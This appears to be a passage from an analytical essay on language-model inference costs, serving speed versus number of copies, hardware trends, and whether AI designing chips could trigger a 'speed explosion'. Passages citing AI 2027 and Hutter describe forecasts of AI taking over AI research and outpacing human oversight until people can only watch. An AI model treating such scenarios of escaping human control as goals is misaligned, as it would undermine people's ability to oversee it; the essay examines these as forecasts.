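An operator who wants more than 47 tokens per second has to split the model across several chips, which then spend part of their time exchanging results. In Erdil's simple model, the fastest setting costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. At the fastest group size, the chips spend about two-thirds of each pass on exchanges and a third on reading weights, but they can still serve a full batch. With 16-bit weights, the 70-billion-parameter example runs at 24 tokens per second on one chip and 236 on 26 chips. Each pass uses 41.8 chip-milliseconds on one chip and 26 × 4.2 = 109 on 26 chips, so running nearly ten times as fast takes 2.6 times as much chip time and raises the cost by the same factor.

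Erdil calls this result "not realistic" because the simple model assumes unlimited network bandwidth. Every user in the batch adds to the data the chips have to exchange. To keep the exchanges short, the operator has to shrink the batch, so fewer users share each reading of the weights.

Erdil's full model includes this effect. The table compares two of its settings for H100s, both with 8-bit weights and speculative decoding. The first suits customers who value speed highly but still care about price. The second is the fastest possible, for which he assumes a single user. Its cost is calculated from his chip counts at $2 per chip-hour.

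| Model | Compromise setting | Cost per million tokens | Fastest setting | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 tokens per second | $0.27 | 189 tokens per second | $71 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 tokens per second | $1.31 | 122 tokens per second | $219 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 tokens per second | $1.10 | 215 tokens per second | $36 |

For Llama 3 70B, gaining the last 77% of speed multiplies the cost by about 260. Few operators would pay that, since adding a handful of users would cut the cost severalfold and barely slow anyone down.

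Long texts make slow service expensive too, because copies don't share their caches. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, must read 36 GB of cache for each new token when the text is 100,000 tokens long. Erdil calculates that this reading alone costs $6.06 per million tokens at any batch size.

### Thirty users for the price of one

LIMINAL, NVIDIA's model of decoding without software delays, gives the most favourable trade-off between speed per user and output per watt. Davies and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 70B with about 4,000 tokens of text. Lowering each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second raised the output per watt nearly thirtyfold. They describe the slowdown as about 10%, though their figures give 7%.

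Under the model's equation, adding users slows each pass only slightly. At 2,059 tokens per second, a pass takes 486 microseconds. On 128 chips, exchanges between them take roughly three-quarters of that time, and reading the weights takes most of the rest. LIMINAL assumes that neither takes longer with more users. Each extra user adds only a 0.67 GB cache, which the chips read in 1.3 microseconds, so thirty extra users lengthen the pass by about 39 microseconds.

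The trade-off between the speed of each copy and total output gets worse as the operator adds users. The next table gives the two extremes for Llama 3 70B on 128 chips. The number of copies is the total output divided by the speed of each copy.

| | 4,000 tokens of text | 128,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a single copy | 2,100 tokens per second | 1,900 tokens per second |
| Speed of each copy at maximum output | 42 tokens per second | 42 tokens per second |
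| Maximum total output | 822,000 tokens per second | 26,000 tokens per second |
| Copies at maximum output | about 19,600 | about 620 |

Slowing each copy fiftyfold allows nearly 20,000 times as many copies when texts are short, but only about 620 times as many when they are long, because the caches fill the memory.

The best type of chip depends on whether the operator wants a few fast copies or many slow ones. For Llama 3 70B with short texts, a wafer-scale design reaches 1.6 times the top speed of chips with ordinary HBM. At that speed, it produces at least ten times as much output per watt. But at low speeds per user, designs that keep everything in SRAM are nearly ten times less cost-effective than the others because they have little room for caches. Davies and colleagues conclude that chips with HBM or another kind of DRAM are better for an operator who needs both fast and slow service.

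### Measurements on real servers

In May 2026 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis timed DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on NVIDIA's GB300 chips. Its *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* gives results for requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The throughput and cost figures count both input and output tokens, so only about a ninth of the tokens counted are new text. The last column, the average number of copies writing at any moment, follows from the first two columns.

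| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens | Copies per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.6 | 10,214 | $0.07 | 65 |
| 25.9 | 6,812 | $0.11 | 29 |
| 36.8 | 1,920 | $0.38 | 5.8 |
| 73.4 | 139 | $5.31 | 0.21 |

Doubling the speed from 17.6 to 36.8 tokens per second makes each token about five times as expensive, and doubling it again multiplies the cost by 14. At the slow end, 24 chips handled up to 4,096 requests at once, while at the fast end 72 chips handled 18. SemiAnalysis tested few settings above 37 tokens per second, so a better one may exist between those it tested.

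This trade-off is far worse than LIMINAL's, partly because real software is slower. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a 2026 analysis of the world's capacity to run language models, fitted its own model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5 and estimated that the chips achieved 30% of their rated memory bandwidth and lost a fixed 5 milliseconds per pass. That delay alone limits a user to 200 passes per second, while LIMINAL allows 0.36 milliseconds for all of Llama 3 70B's exchanges.

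The first few extra users save less with DeepSeek-V4-Pro than they would with a dense model like Llama, because DeepSeek's model uses only 6 of its 384 routed experts per layer for each token, and different users mostly need different experts. SemiAnalysis also tested the model without speculative decoding, a technique that helps most when few users share the machine.

Other measurements show cost rising less steeply with speed. *InferenceX, explained*, a summary of SemiAnalysis' benchmark data by the vendor Morph, lists results for Kimi K3 on B300 chips with requests from a coding agent. Raising the speed from 50 to 200 tokens per second roughly tripled the cost, from $0.10 to $0.31 per million tokens. But agents resend much of their input at every step, and a server that reuses its earlier work on that input can make the average token look cheap at any speed.

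A price can also be low because the chip is rarely idle. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 and increased the load from 1 to 200 requests per second. The cost fell from $7.60 to $0.31 per million output tokens, while the 99th-percentile time per token rose from 7 to 77 milliseconds. At 25 requests per second, the cost was already $0.37 and the time was 38 milliseconds. Most of the saving therefore came from having enough customers, and the further slowdown from 38 to 77 milliseconds cut the cost by only about 16%.

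Operators also give up throughput to shorten the wait for the first token. In *Human-less LLM Serving*, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on eight Nvidia H20 chips. The strictest setting cut throughput by 15% with 8,000 tokens of text and by 60% with 64,000. They argue that software agents do not need quick responses, because no person is watching. That holds for a company that has thousands of independent tasks and mainly cares about total output. But an agent working through one long chain of dependent steps still finishes later if every response is slow.

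### What customers pay for speed

Anthropic sells the same model at different speeds. Willison (2026) reported that its first fast mode, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, ran 2.5 times as fast as the standard service and cost six times as much, at $150 per million output tokens instead of $25. Anthropic cut the fast price to $50 for Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*, which quotes the launch announcement. Opus 5, released in July 2026, kept the same prices, according to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), which cites Anthropic's documentation. The article also lists a cheaper batch service for work that can wait.

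| Service for Claude Opus 5 | Relative speed | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | no immediate answer | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| Standard | 1 | $5 | $25 |
| Fast | 2.5 | $10 | $50 |

A fast copy costs five times as much per hour, because it writes 2.5 times as many tokens at twice the price per token. If the standard speed is 60 tokens per second, an hour of continuous writing costs $5.40 in output tokens at that speed and $27 in fast mode. For $27, a customer could run five standard copies and get twice as much text. At the February price, one fast copy cost as much as fifteen standard ones.

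Customers can also spend the money on a better model. Finout (2026) lists the standard price of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's more capable model, at $10 for input and $50 for output, the same as Opus 5 in fast mode.

These prices don't show how much the extra speed costs Anthropic to provide. The fall from six times the standard price to twice may reflect better software, more suitable hardware or a smaller profit margin. Erdil found that the speeds and prices on offer in 2024 were consistent with customers valuing a token roughly in proportion to the cube of the speed at which it is generated. By that rule, 2.5 times the speed would be worth nearly 16 times the price. Anthropic evidently doesn't expect all its customers to value speed this highly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, it recommended the first fast mode for live debugging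 and other urgent work, and the standard mode for long autonomous runs.

### A hundred thousand chips

Suppose a company runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 100,000 GB300 chips, with requests like those in the SemiAnalysis test. At 17.6 tokens per second, it can run

100,000 × 10,214 ÷ 9 ÷ 17.6 ≈ 6.4 million copies

At 73.4 tokens per second, it can run

100,000 × 139 ÷ 9 ÷ 73.4 ≈ 21,000 copies

Steinhardt estimates that people think at 380 words per minute, or 8.4 tokens per second. By that estimate, the company can run either 6.4 million copies that think about twice as fast as a person or 21,000 copies that think about nine times as fast. Together, the slower copies write over 70 times as much as the faster ones.

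AI 2027, a 2025 forecast in which AI takes over AI research, assumes that many copies will run at high speed. In its scenario, 50,000 reliable agents think at 15 times human speed in September 2026, and 330,000 superhuman AI researchers think at 57 times human speed in October 2027. Its *Compute Forecast* predicts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second, with 6% of its compute.

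At 1.33 tokens per word, 500 words per second is about 665 tokens per second. OpenAI already offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, but running a million copies at 665 is much harder, since together they would write 665 million tokens per second. Based on the SemiAnalysis results, about 590,000 GB300 chips could produce that much text, but they would be running 38 million copies at 17.6 tokens per second each. At the fastest setting in the test, the same output would take 43 million chips, and each copy would still run at a ninth of the required speed.

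LIMINAL's equation gives a more encouraging estimate. It implies that 128 of the study's standard chips could run about 770 copies of Llama 3 70B, each at 665 tokens per second with 4,000 tokens of text, so a million copies would need about 170,000 chips. With 128,000 tokens each, those 128 chips could run only 24 copies, and a million would need more than five million chips. Copies doing research would probably need long texts, and a superintelligent model might be much larger than 70 billion parameters. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the algorithmic improvements that AI 2027 predicts by then.

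### Hardware overhang

A *hardware overhang* exists when the world, or a single developer, already has far more computing hardware than a new AI needs. The developer can then run many copies at once or speed each one up, without waiting for more chips.

One argument for expecting an overhang is that training a model takes far more computing than running one copy. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while running the model takes about two. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. At the same rate of operations, the same chips could run it through 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days. That is 5.2 million tokens per second, enough for about 104,000 copies at 50 tokens per second. The number of parameters cancels out, so the result is the same for models of any size.

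In practice the number would be lower, because chips use less of their capacity when generating text than when processing prompts. Erdil estimates that they use a third to a fifth as much when generating text at practical speeds. If training is about as efficient as prompt processing, the developer could run roughly 20,000 to 35,000 copies.

A better algorithm could create a larger overhang if it suddenly let a capable AI run on much less hardware. How much larger depends on how much computation the AI would still need. Epoch AI counts 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, each of which can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Considering only operations per second, these chips could run 8.5 million minds if each needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain, but only eight if each needed Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹.

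An overhang increases the number of copies more easily than their speed, because a single copy can make use of only so many chips.

The main objection to the argument is that developers already use the existing chips to train other models and serve customers, so a new AI would have to displace that work. Epoch AI's estimates give this some support. Epoch calculates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the text. It estimates potential demand at current prices at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. It also finds that supply grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the available indicators of demand grow about tenfold.

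The two ranges overlap, so they do not show that the world has already run out of capacity. The authors think these chips could have handled all the tokens that providers currently process, at least with short and medium texts. They see Anthropic's lower usage limits at peak hours as a sign of scarcity, and they expect scarcity to raise the price of tokens from large models. Up to July 2026, however, the standard price of Anthropic's Opus models had not changed since Opus 4.5, and the fast mode had become cheaper. This is only weak evidence against a shortage, because a provider can ration a scarce service without raising its price.

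A shortage of memory chips would reduce the number of copies even if processors were plentiful. The GB300 has the same memory bandwidth as the GB200 but 50% more memory. In the SemiAnalysis test, it produced up to 2.83 times as much output per chip at the same speed per user, because the extra memory allowed larger batches. If electricity were scarce, operators would have a strong reason not to run copies alone. In LIMINAL's example, each token takes nearly thirty times as much energy for a lone user as for users who share hardware and accept 7% less speed.

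Even when every chip is in use, a developer can move its own chips to a more valuable task. In AI 2027's forecast, the million fast copies use 6% of the leading company's computing resources, while research experiments use 35% and generating training data uses another 20%. The company could double the number of copies by taking about a sixth of the computing resources it had set aside for experiments. The copies would then have fewer experiments to learn from, which could slow their research even as their number grew.

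## How hardware progress raises the cap, and whether AI could hasten it

New chips raise both the speed of one copy and the number of copies a machine can run. The parts that limit the speed of one copy have mostly improved more slowly than the parts that limit the number of copies. AI systems that design chips might bring the next generation sooner, and some writers have argued that speeds would then rise without limit within a few years.

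### How fast each part improves

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. He changed the interval to two years in 1975, and the forecast became known as Moore's law. It describes the number of transistors, not their speed. By Nvidia's specifications, the P100 of 2016 has about 25 million transistors per square millimetre and the H100 of 2022 about 98 million, so density doubled roughly every three years. Designers have also put more silicon in each product. A B200 has two large pieces where an H100 has one.

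Rahman finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the 16-bit FLOP/s of AI chips grew by 36% a year. Part of this growth came from more transistors, and part from circuits specialized for AI work. Epoch AI estimates that raw operations per second grew by only about 20% a year, excluding gains from matrix units and shorter number formats.

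Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than 16-bit arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* covers 47 chips up to 2023 and finds that bandwidth doubled every four years, with a plausible range of three to five. Memory capacity has also lagged behind arithmetic speed. From the V100 of 2017 to the GB200, the arithmetic a chip can do per gigabyte of memory rose about 34-fold, according to Li and colleagues.

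SRAM has nearly stopped shrinking. The memory cell in the 2-nanometre process of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, takes up 0.0175 square micrometres, compared with 0.021 in its 5-nanometre process five years earlier. This limited Cerebras's third wafer, which has 54% more transistors than its second (4 trillion, up from 2.6 trillion) but only 10% more SRAM (44 GB, up from 40 GB). Chips that keep a whole model in SRAM will therefore need more silicon for larger models, not just a newer process.

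The delay in sending data between chips has no established trend. Epoch AI lists the bandwidth of the H100's links, 900 gigabytes per second, but gives no growth rate for bandwidth either. Nvidia doubled that bandwidth for the B200, but higher bandwidth does not reduce the delay for a small message.

The performance of clusters has grown much faster than that of single chips. Epoch AI reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers rose 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while their cost and power use doubled every year.

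| Resource | Growth per year | Period | Source | What it mainly raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 26% | 2016–2022 | Nvidia's P100 and H100 | Throughput |
| Clock rate | 7% | 2021–2026 | AMD's MI250X and MI455X | Both, but little for decoding |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per chip | 36% | Long-run trend | Rahman | Throughput |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 19% | Up to 2023 | Epoch AI | Both |
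| SRAM density | 4% | 2020–2025 | TSMC's memory cells | Both, on chips that use it for weights |
| Delay between chips | No established trend | – | – | Serial speed |
| Performance of the largest clusters | 150% | 2019–2025 | Epoch AI | Throughput |
| Compute per dollar | 30% | Long-run trend | Epoch AI | Throughput |

These rates depend on which chips the trend includes. Epoch AI also compares the P100 with the GB300 of 2025, which costs about 5.5 times as much and performs about 200 times as well. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, or 49% a year.

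The combined capacity of all the world's AI chips has grown fastest of all. Epoch AI estimates that total arithmetic capacity has risen 3.4-fold a year and total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. At that rate, total bandwidth would grow about 280-fold over four years. Bandwidth per chip would only double in that time at the rate up to 2023, and the rest would come from making more chips, which mainly allow more copies of the AI software to run.

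The number of copies that can run may be growing faster than computing power alone suggests. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The capacity figure comes from an index that also counts memory and communication between chips.

### One model on three generations of chips

To show what these rates mean for one user, we can run the 70-billion-parameter example, with 16-bit weights and a short text, on three Nvidia chips. The A100 (2020) has a memory bandwidth of 2.04 TB/s. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives 3.35 TB/s for the H100 (2022) and 8 TB/s for the B200 (2024).

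| | A100 | H100 | B200 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | 989 trillion | 2,250 trillion | 7.2 times |
| Most tokens per second that the arithmetic allows, all users together | 2,200 | 7,100 | 16,100 | 7.2 times |
| Tokens per second for one user, one chip | 15 | 24 | 57 | 3.9 times |
| Tokens per second for one user, fastest group of chips | 196 | 236 | 333 | 1.7 times |

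The one-chip figures are bandwidth divided by 140 GB of weights. They assume the weights fit in the chip's memory, which is true only of the B200. The last row uses Erdil's simple model, with one microsecond per hop on all three chips. Over two generations, arithmetic speed rose sevenfold but the top speed of one copy less than doubled, because each hop in the exchanges took as long as before.

The number of chips needed to run one copy at top speed also fell, from about 36 A100s to about 14 B200s. An operator with 1,000 chips could therefore run about 28 copies at top speed on A100s and 69 on B200s. Even at the setting that favours speed most, hardware progress increased the number of copies more than their speed.

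Shorter number formats can make the gain from newer chips look larger. SemiAnalysis lists 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the B200, which is 29 times the A100's 16-bit rate. A single user does get faster answers with 4-bit weights, but an A100 with suitable software can store them too, so most of that speedup comes from the model's format rather than the newer chip.

Some new products give a single user almost no extra speed. By Epoch AI's figures, a rack of GB300 chips does 1.5 times as many 4-bit operations per second as a rack of GB200s, but both read memory at 576 TB/s. A model limited by memory bandwidth would run equally fast on either.

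### Where the gain goes

People who use the newest model may not notice even a real gain in speed. For a single user whose model waits for memory, roughly

time for an answer = tokens written × bytes read per token ÷ memory bandwidth

From the A100 to the B200, bandwidth rose 3.9-fold. If a developer used the new chips for a model that reads twice as many bytes per token and writes ten times as many tokens, an answer would take about five times as long as before (2 × 10 ÷ 3.9). Developers make this choice because the answer should also be better.

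*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models, because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. But much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from models that cost more to run, so users who always switched to the best model would have missed much of the fall in price.

The extra capacity has gone into some parts of the calculation more than others. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, but Li and colleagues find that the arithmetic per token has stayed level or fallen, because many newer models are mixtures of experts. Models now process much longer texts, which makes each token take longer. Grok-1 could handle 8,000 tokens, and newer reasoning models handle 128,000 to 160,000.

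Providers can also use a faster chip to serve more customers at the old speed. They can then earn more per chip or charge less, but customers don't get faster replies.

No good time series of served speeds exists to settle how these effects have balanced out, because providers replace their models too often. The closest substitute is to compare leading models at two dates. In April 2023, Steinhardt measured GPT-4 at 370 words per minute, or about 8 tokens per second. In 2026, Grok 4.6 ran at 58 tokens per second on an ordinary service, and OpenAI's claims imply about 54 for the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a roughly sevenfold rise in a little over three years.

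The comparison mixes different models, companies and methods of measurement, so it is only a rough guide. Nobody outside the companies knows which chips they used. If GPT-4 ran on A100s and the newer models run on B200s, the 3.9-fold rise in bandwidth would explain about 70% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. If GPT-4 already ran on H100s, bandwidth would explain a little less than half. Software must have contributed too. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes new hardware as improving performance in yearly jumps and software as improving it continuously.

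Tokens now come about seven times as fast, but a whole answer can take longer because reasoning models write many more of them. At 8 tokens per second, GPT-4 needed about a minute for a 500-token reply. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens at 55 per second needs about six minutes.

### Chips on the way

The major vendors now release AI chips roughly once a year, according to Patel and Singh. Google released its seventh-generation TPU in November 2025, and Amazon began shipping Trainium3 a month later.

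Epoch AI notes that Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, has started shipping, but that Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that Rubin would have a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s, 2.75 times the B200's. If the chips deliver this, the model in the example would run at 157 tokens per second on one chip. On the fastest group of chips, it would reach about 510 tokens per second if exchanges between chips took as long as before, which is 53% faster than with the B200.

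Later products are less certain. In March 2025 Nvidia outlined plans for Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin, in 2027 and a new generation called Feynman in 2028. Dates and specifications on such roadmaps often change, and a higher peak bandwidth does not guarantee that software will use it.

### The speed explosion

So far, people have set this pace. In a *speed explosion*, AI systems would design faster computers, run faster on them, and so design the next computers sooner. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) credits the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996.

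Yudkowsky's version starts from a regular doubling of computing speed every two years, which is how long human engineers need. AIs that think as fast as those engineers would also need two years for the first doubling. They would then run at twice the speed and do the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that would take six months, then three, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

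The sum never exceeds four however many terms it has. On these assumptions, speed would pass every finite level within four years.

Chalmers adds that if each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would grow without limit in the same four years. He treats growth in speed and growth in intelligence as independent, since a machine can become faster without becoming more intelligent.

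Chalmers does not believe that speed would become infinite, because the laws of physics limit how fast a computer can be. But he thinks human thought is probably nowhere near those limits, so the same process could carry speed and intelligence far beyond the human level in a fairly short time. He also thinks that software is the main obstacle to building human-level AI, and that hardware trends are a poor guide to when it will arrive. Yudkowsky has since marked his 1996 article, which predicted a singularity by 2021, as obsolete, and he no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends.

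### Six months in the factory

The four-year sum counts only the time that designers spend thinking. Suppose a factory also needs six months to make each new generation, and that the AIs cannot shorten this. The calendar time for n doublings is then

4 × (1 − 1 ÷ 2ⁿ) + n ÷ 2 years

The first part still approaches four years, but the second part grows by half a year with every doubling and has no limit.

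| Doublings | Speed relative to the first AIs | Years, design only | Years, with six months of manufacture each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | just under 4 | 9.0 |
| 20 | about a million | just under 4 | 14.0 |

Because manufacturing takes time, speed no longer grows without bound within a finite period, but it still grows very fast. After the first few generations, it doubles about every six months, compared with every two years for human engineers in Yudkowsky's starting assumption. A thousandfold increase in nine years would change the world almost as much as the same increase in four years.

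The AIs might also improve the factory. If each generation cut the manufacturing time by a tenth, total manufacturing time across all generations would be 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 years, and the finite limit would return at nine years. But this requires the manufacturing time to shrink towards zero. Heating, coating and etching a wafer take some minimum time, and any fixed minimum, even a day, removes the limit again.

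Sotala makes the same reservation. He expects the design cycle to keep getting shorter until it reaches a fundamental barrier or a bottleneck, such as the time needed to build the computers. This holds only if the minds doing the research can take advantage of the faster hardware they produce.

### Harder problems and slower gains

The argument also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last. If each one takes r times as much, the calendar times for design are 2, 2 × (r ÷ 2), 2 × (r ÷ 2)² and so on. For r below 2, they add up to

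4 ÷ (2 − r) years

With r = 1.5, the limit rises from four years to eight. With r = 2, every doubling takes two years, so progress never accelerates.

Past chip research gives a rough idea of r. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings, that is an increase of 15% per doubling. With r = 1.15, the limit would be about 4.7 years, so this growth in difficulty would barely delay the explosion. However, the estimate is based on human researchers working in parallel, and the work could get harder more quickly as transistors approach the size of atoms.

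A more serious problem is that chip progress no longer speeds up a single mind very much. When Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, clock rates were rising quickly, so a computer twice as good ran most programs about twice as fast. In the three-generation example, 2.85 doublings of arithmetic capacity made the fastest copy only 1.7 times as fast, or about 1.2 times per doubling. If AI designers gained speed at that rate, successive doublings would take 2.0, 1.7, 1.4 years and so on, for a total of about twelve years instead of four, before adding the time needed for manufacturing.

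Chalmers mentions in a footnote that Solomonoff also discussed what could be called a population explosion, in which the number of AI researchers grows rapidly. This version fits current hardware better, because better chips allow many more copies. If twice as many researchers did the work twice as fast, the doublings would again take 2, 1 and 0.5 years, and so on, but research is rarely so easy to divide. If twice as many researchers were only 1.4 times as productive, the doublings would take nearly seven years in total. A chain of experiments in which each depends on the last would gain little from extra researchers.

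### What outsiders would see

An outside observer would first notice a speed explosion as industrial activity. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes a scenario in which fast software minds supply the blueprints for computers, but machines in ordinary factories still have to build them. People play a shrinking part because they are too slow, until they can only watch matter being rearranged in ways they do not understand.

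Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers of the same quality. He considers an inward explosion interesting to outsiders and an outward one a threat to them, because it would compete with them for resources. He describes progress in his own time as a mixture of both. Recent growth has been more outward than inward, judging by how much more the world's total computing power has grown than that of any single chip.

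If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their virtual surroundings equally, the minds might notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. If the extra power goes into running more minds, no individual thinks faster. Hutter concludes that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion, and that the minds inside and observers outside might both be unable to recognize one.

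For a while, outsiders could record the fast minds and study the recordings in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only rough statistics. Hutter compares this to watching a black hole from a safe distance.

Hutter's analysis of a sped-up agent applies directly to chip design. An agent that becomes faster than its surroundings has more time to think about each observation. For designers running at 1,024 times human speed, a six-month wait for a test chip would feel like 512 years. They could simulate and check a great deal in that time, but they could not learn anything that requires testing the finished chip. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what an agent can do with a given amount of information, though he considers this much less clear than the benefit of extra thought.

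### AI in chip design today

AI already does some of the work of designing chips. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a machine-learning system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that takes engineers months. Google later named the system AlphaChip and has used it for several generations of its TPU. In the latest generation for which Google reported results, AlphaChip's layouts had about 6% less wiring than the engineers' layouts.

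Other specialists dispute how good the method is. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, found that an older optimization technique and commercial software usually did better on the designs they tested. Google replied that the group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, as its own engineers do. The method handles only one stage of chip design, and shorter wires save some power and reduce delay but do not double a chip's speed or efficiency.

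Newer systems work on circuits and software directly. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent based on its Gemini models, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. It also made an important matrix-multiplication program 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The overall gain was smaller because that program accounted for only a small part of the training time, as described by Amdahl's law.

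If Sankaralingam is right that human designers have neglected communication between chips, AI designers could raise serial speed more than past trends suggest. In Erdil's simple model, cutting the time per hop tenfold would raise the speed of the 70-billion-parameter example on B200s from 333 to about 1,390 tokens per second. But nobody has yet shown that an AI can find and build such an improvement.

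Turning an idea into a working computer also takes a long time. *Why Memory, Not Compute, Is the Bottleneck for Next‑Gen AI Chips*, a secondary article from Architects' Tech Alliance, gives about one year for design and one for deployment. That roughly agrees with Google's first TPU, which took 15 months from the start of design to reach Google's data centres, a pace the company considered unusually quick. An advanced wafer spends around three months in the factory, and packaging and testing take more time. Even Taalas expects each new version of its hard-wired chip to take two months.

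If designing a chip and deploying it take a year each, an AI that designed the chip instantly would cut the cycle from two years to one. Vendors release a new chip every year because several teams work on overlapping generations. The overlap makes releases more frequent, but it doesn't shorten the time from starting a design to deploying the chip, which the speed explosion depends on.

New factories take longer still. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021, and volume production started there in late 2024. An AI that needed a new kind of transistor, or many more chips than existing plants can make, would also have to wait for construction, equipment and trial production.

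### Speed without new chips

Better software doesn't require manufacturing new hardware, and this is the best reply available to people who expect a speed explosion. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. An AI that found improvements like these could install them the same day and start its next round of research at the higher speed.

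Software improvements have already sped up language models. Speculative decoding, for example, made them two to three times faster. AIs that could find one such improvement a month would raise speeds faster than any chip factory could by making better chips.

It is uncertain how long software improvements could continue. The planning problem was probably a favourable case, since Sotala gives a factor of only about 30,000 for another type of optimization over a slightly longer period, and many algorithms have improved far less. Each technique also eventually stops producing further gains, as drafting does once the easy tokens are guessed. Hutter doubts that software improvements on a fixed amount of hardware could produce an explosion of intelligence, though he does not offer a proof.

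The world's total computing power already grows 3.4-fold a year, so AI designers would have to beat a doubling time of about seven months to speed it up. That is close to the six-month doublings that remain in the model with a factory. The growth comes mainly from spending more on chips each year, a boom that may not last. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

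Without more spending, the growth would fall back towards the 30% a year by which compute per dollar improves. If AI designers made new chip generations arrive twice as often, each with the same improvement as now, that rate would rise to 69%, since 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69. This would be a large change for the chip industry, but it would still take more than a year for the same money to buy twice as many copies, and longer for any one copy to run twice as fast.

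## How fast physics allows a computer to be

Physical laws limit even the best-designed computers. Some set a minimum time for a single step, others cap the total work a machine can do per second, and others set a minimum energy for each operation. The table lists these limits from the most remote to the nearest.

| Limit | Value | What it bounds | Distance from today's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
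| Quantum mechanics, for one kilogram of matter | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second | Throughput | about 10³¹ times |
| Strength of chemical bonds | 10¹⁵ changes of state per second | One step | about 100,000 times |
| Landauer's limit at room temperature | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit | Energy | over 10,000 times, for one transistor |
| Conventional transistors | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule | Energy | about 200 times |
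| Signal speed in a 2-metre machine | 500,000 passes per second through 100 layers | A chain of steps | about 150 times |

### One kilogram at the quantum limit

To carry out a logical operation, a physical system has to change into a state that is distinguishable from the old one. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this change. By a theorem of Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin,

shortest time = π × ħ ÷ (2 × E)

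where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.0545 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. A system with twice the energy can change twice as fast.

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He counted all the energy in its mass, E = mc², which gives at most

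2 × 8.987 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (π × 1.0545 × 10⁻³⁴) = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

An H100 has 80 billion transistors. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ changes per second.

Lloyd's figure is a limit on total throughput. Dividing the energy among a million logic gates, rather than giving it all to one, makes each gate a million times slower and leaves the total unchanged. With its memory full, Lloyd's computer holds about 10³¹ bits, and each can change about 10¹⁹ times per second. But light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the computer's ten centimetres. If each step of a calculation needs a result from the far side, the calculation could therefore run at only about three billion steps per second, roughly the clock rate of an ordinary laptop.

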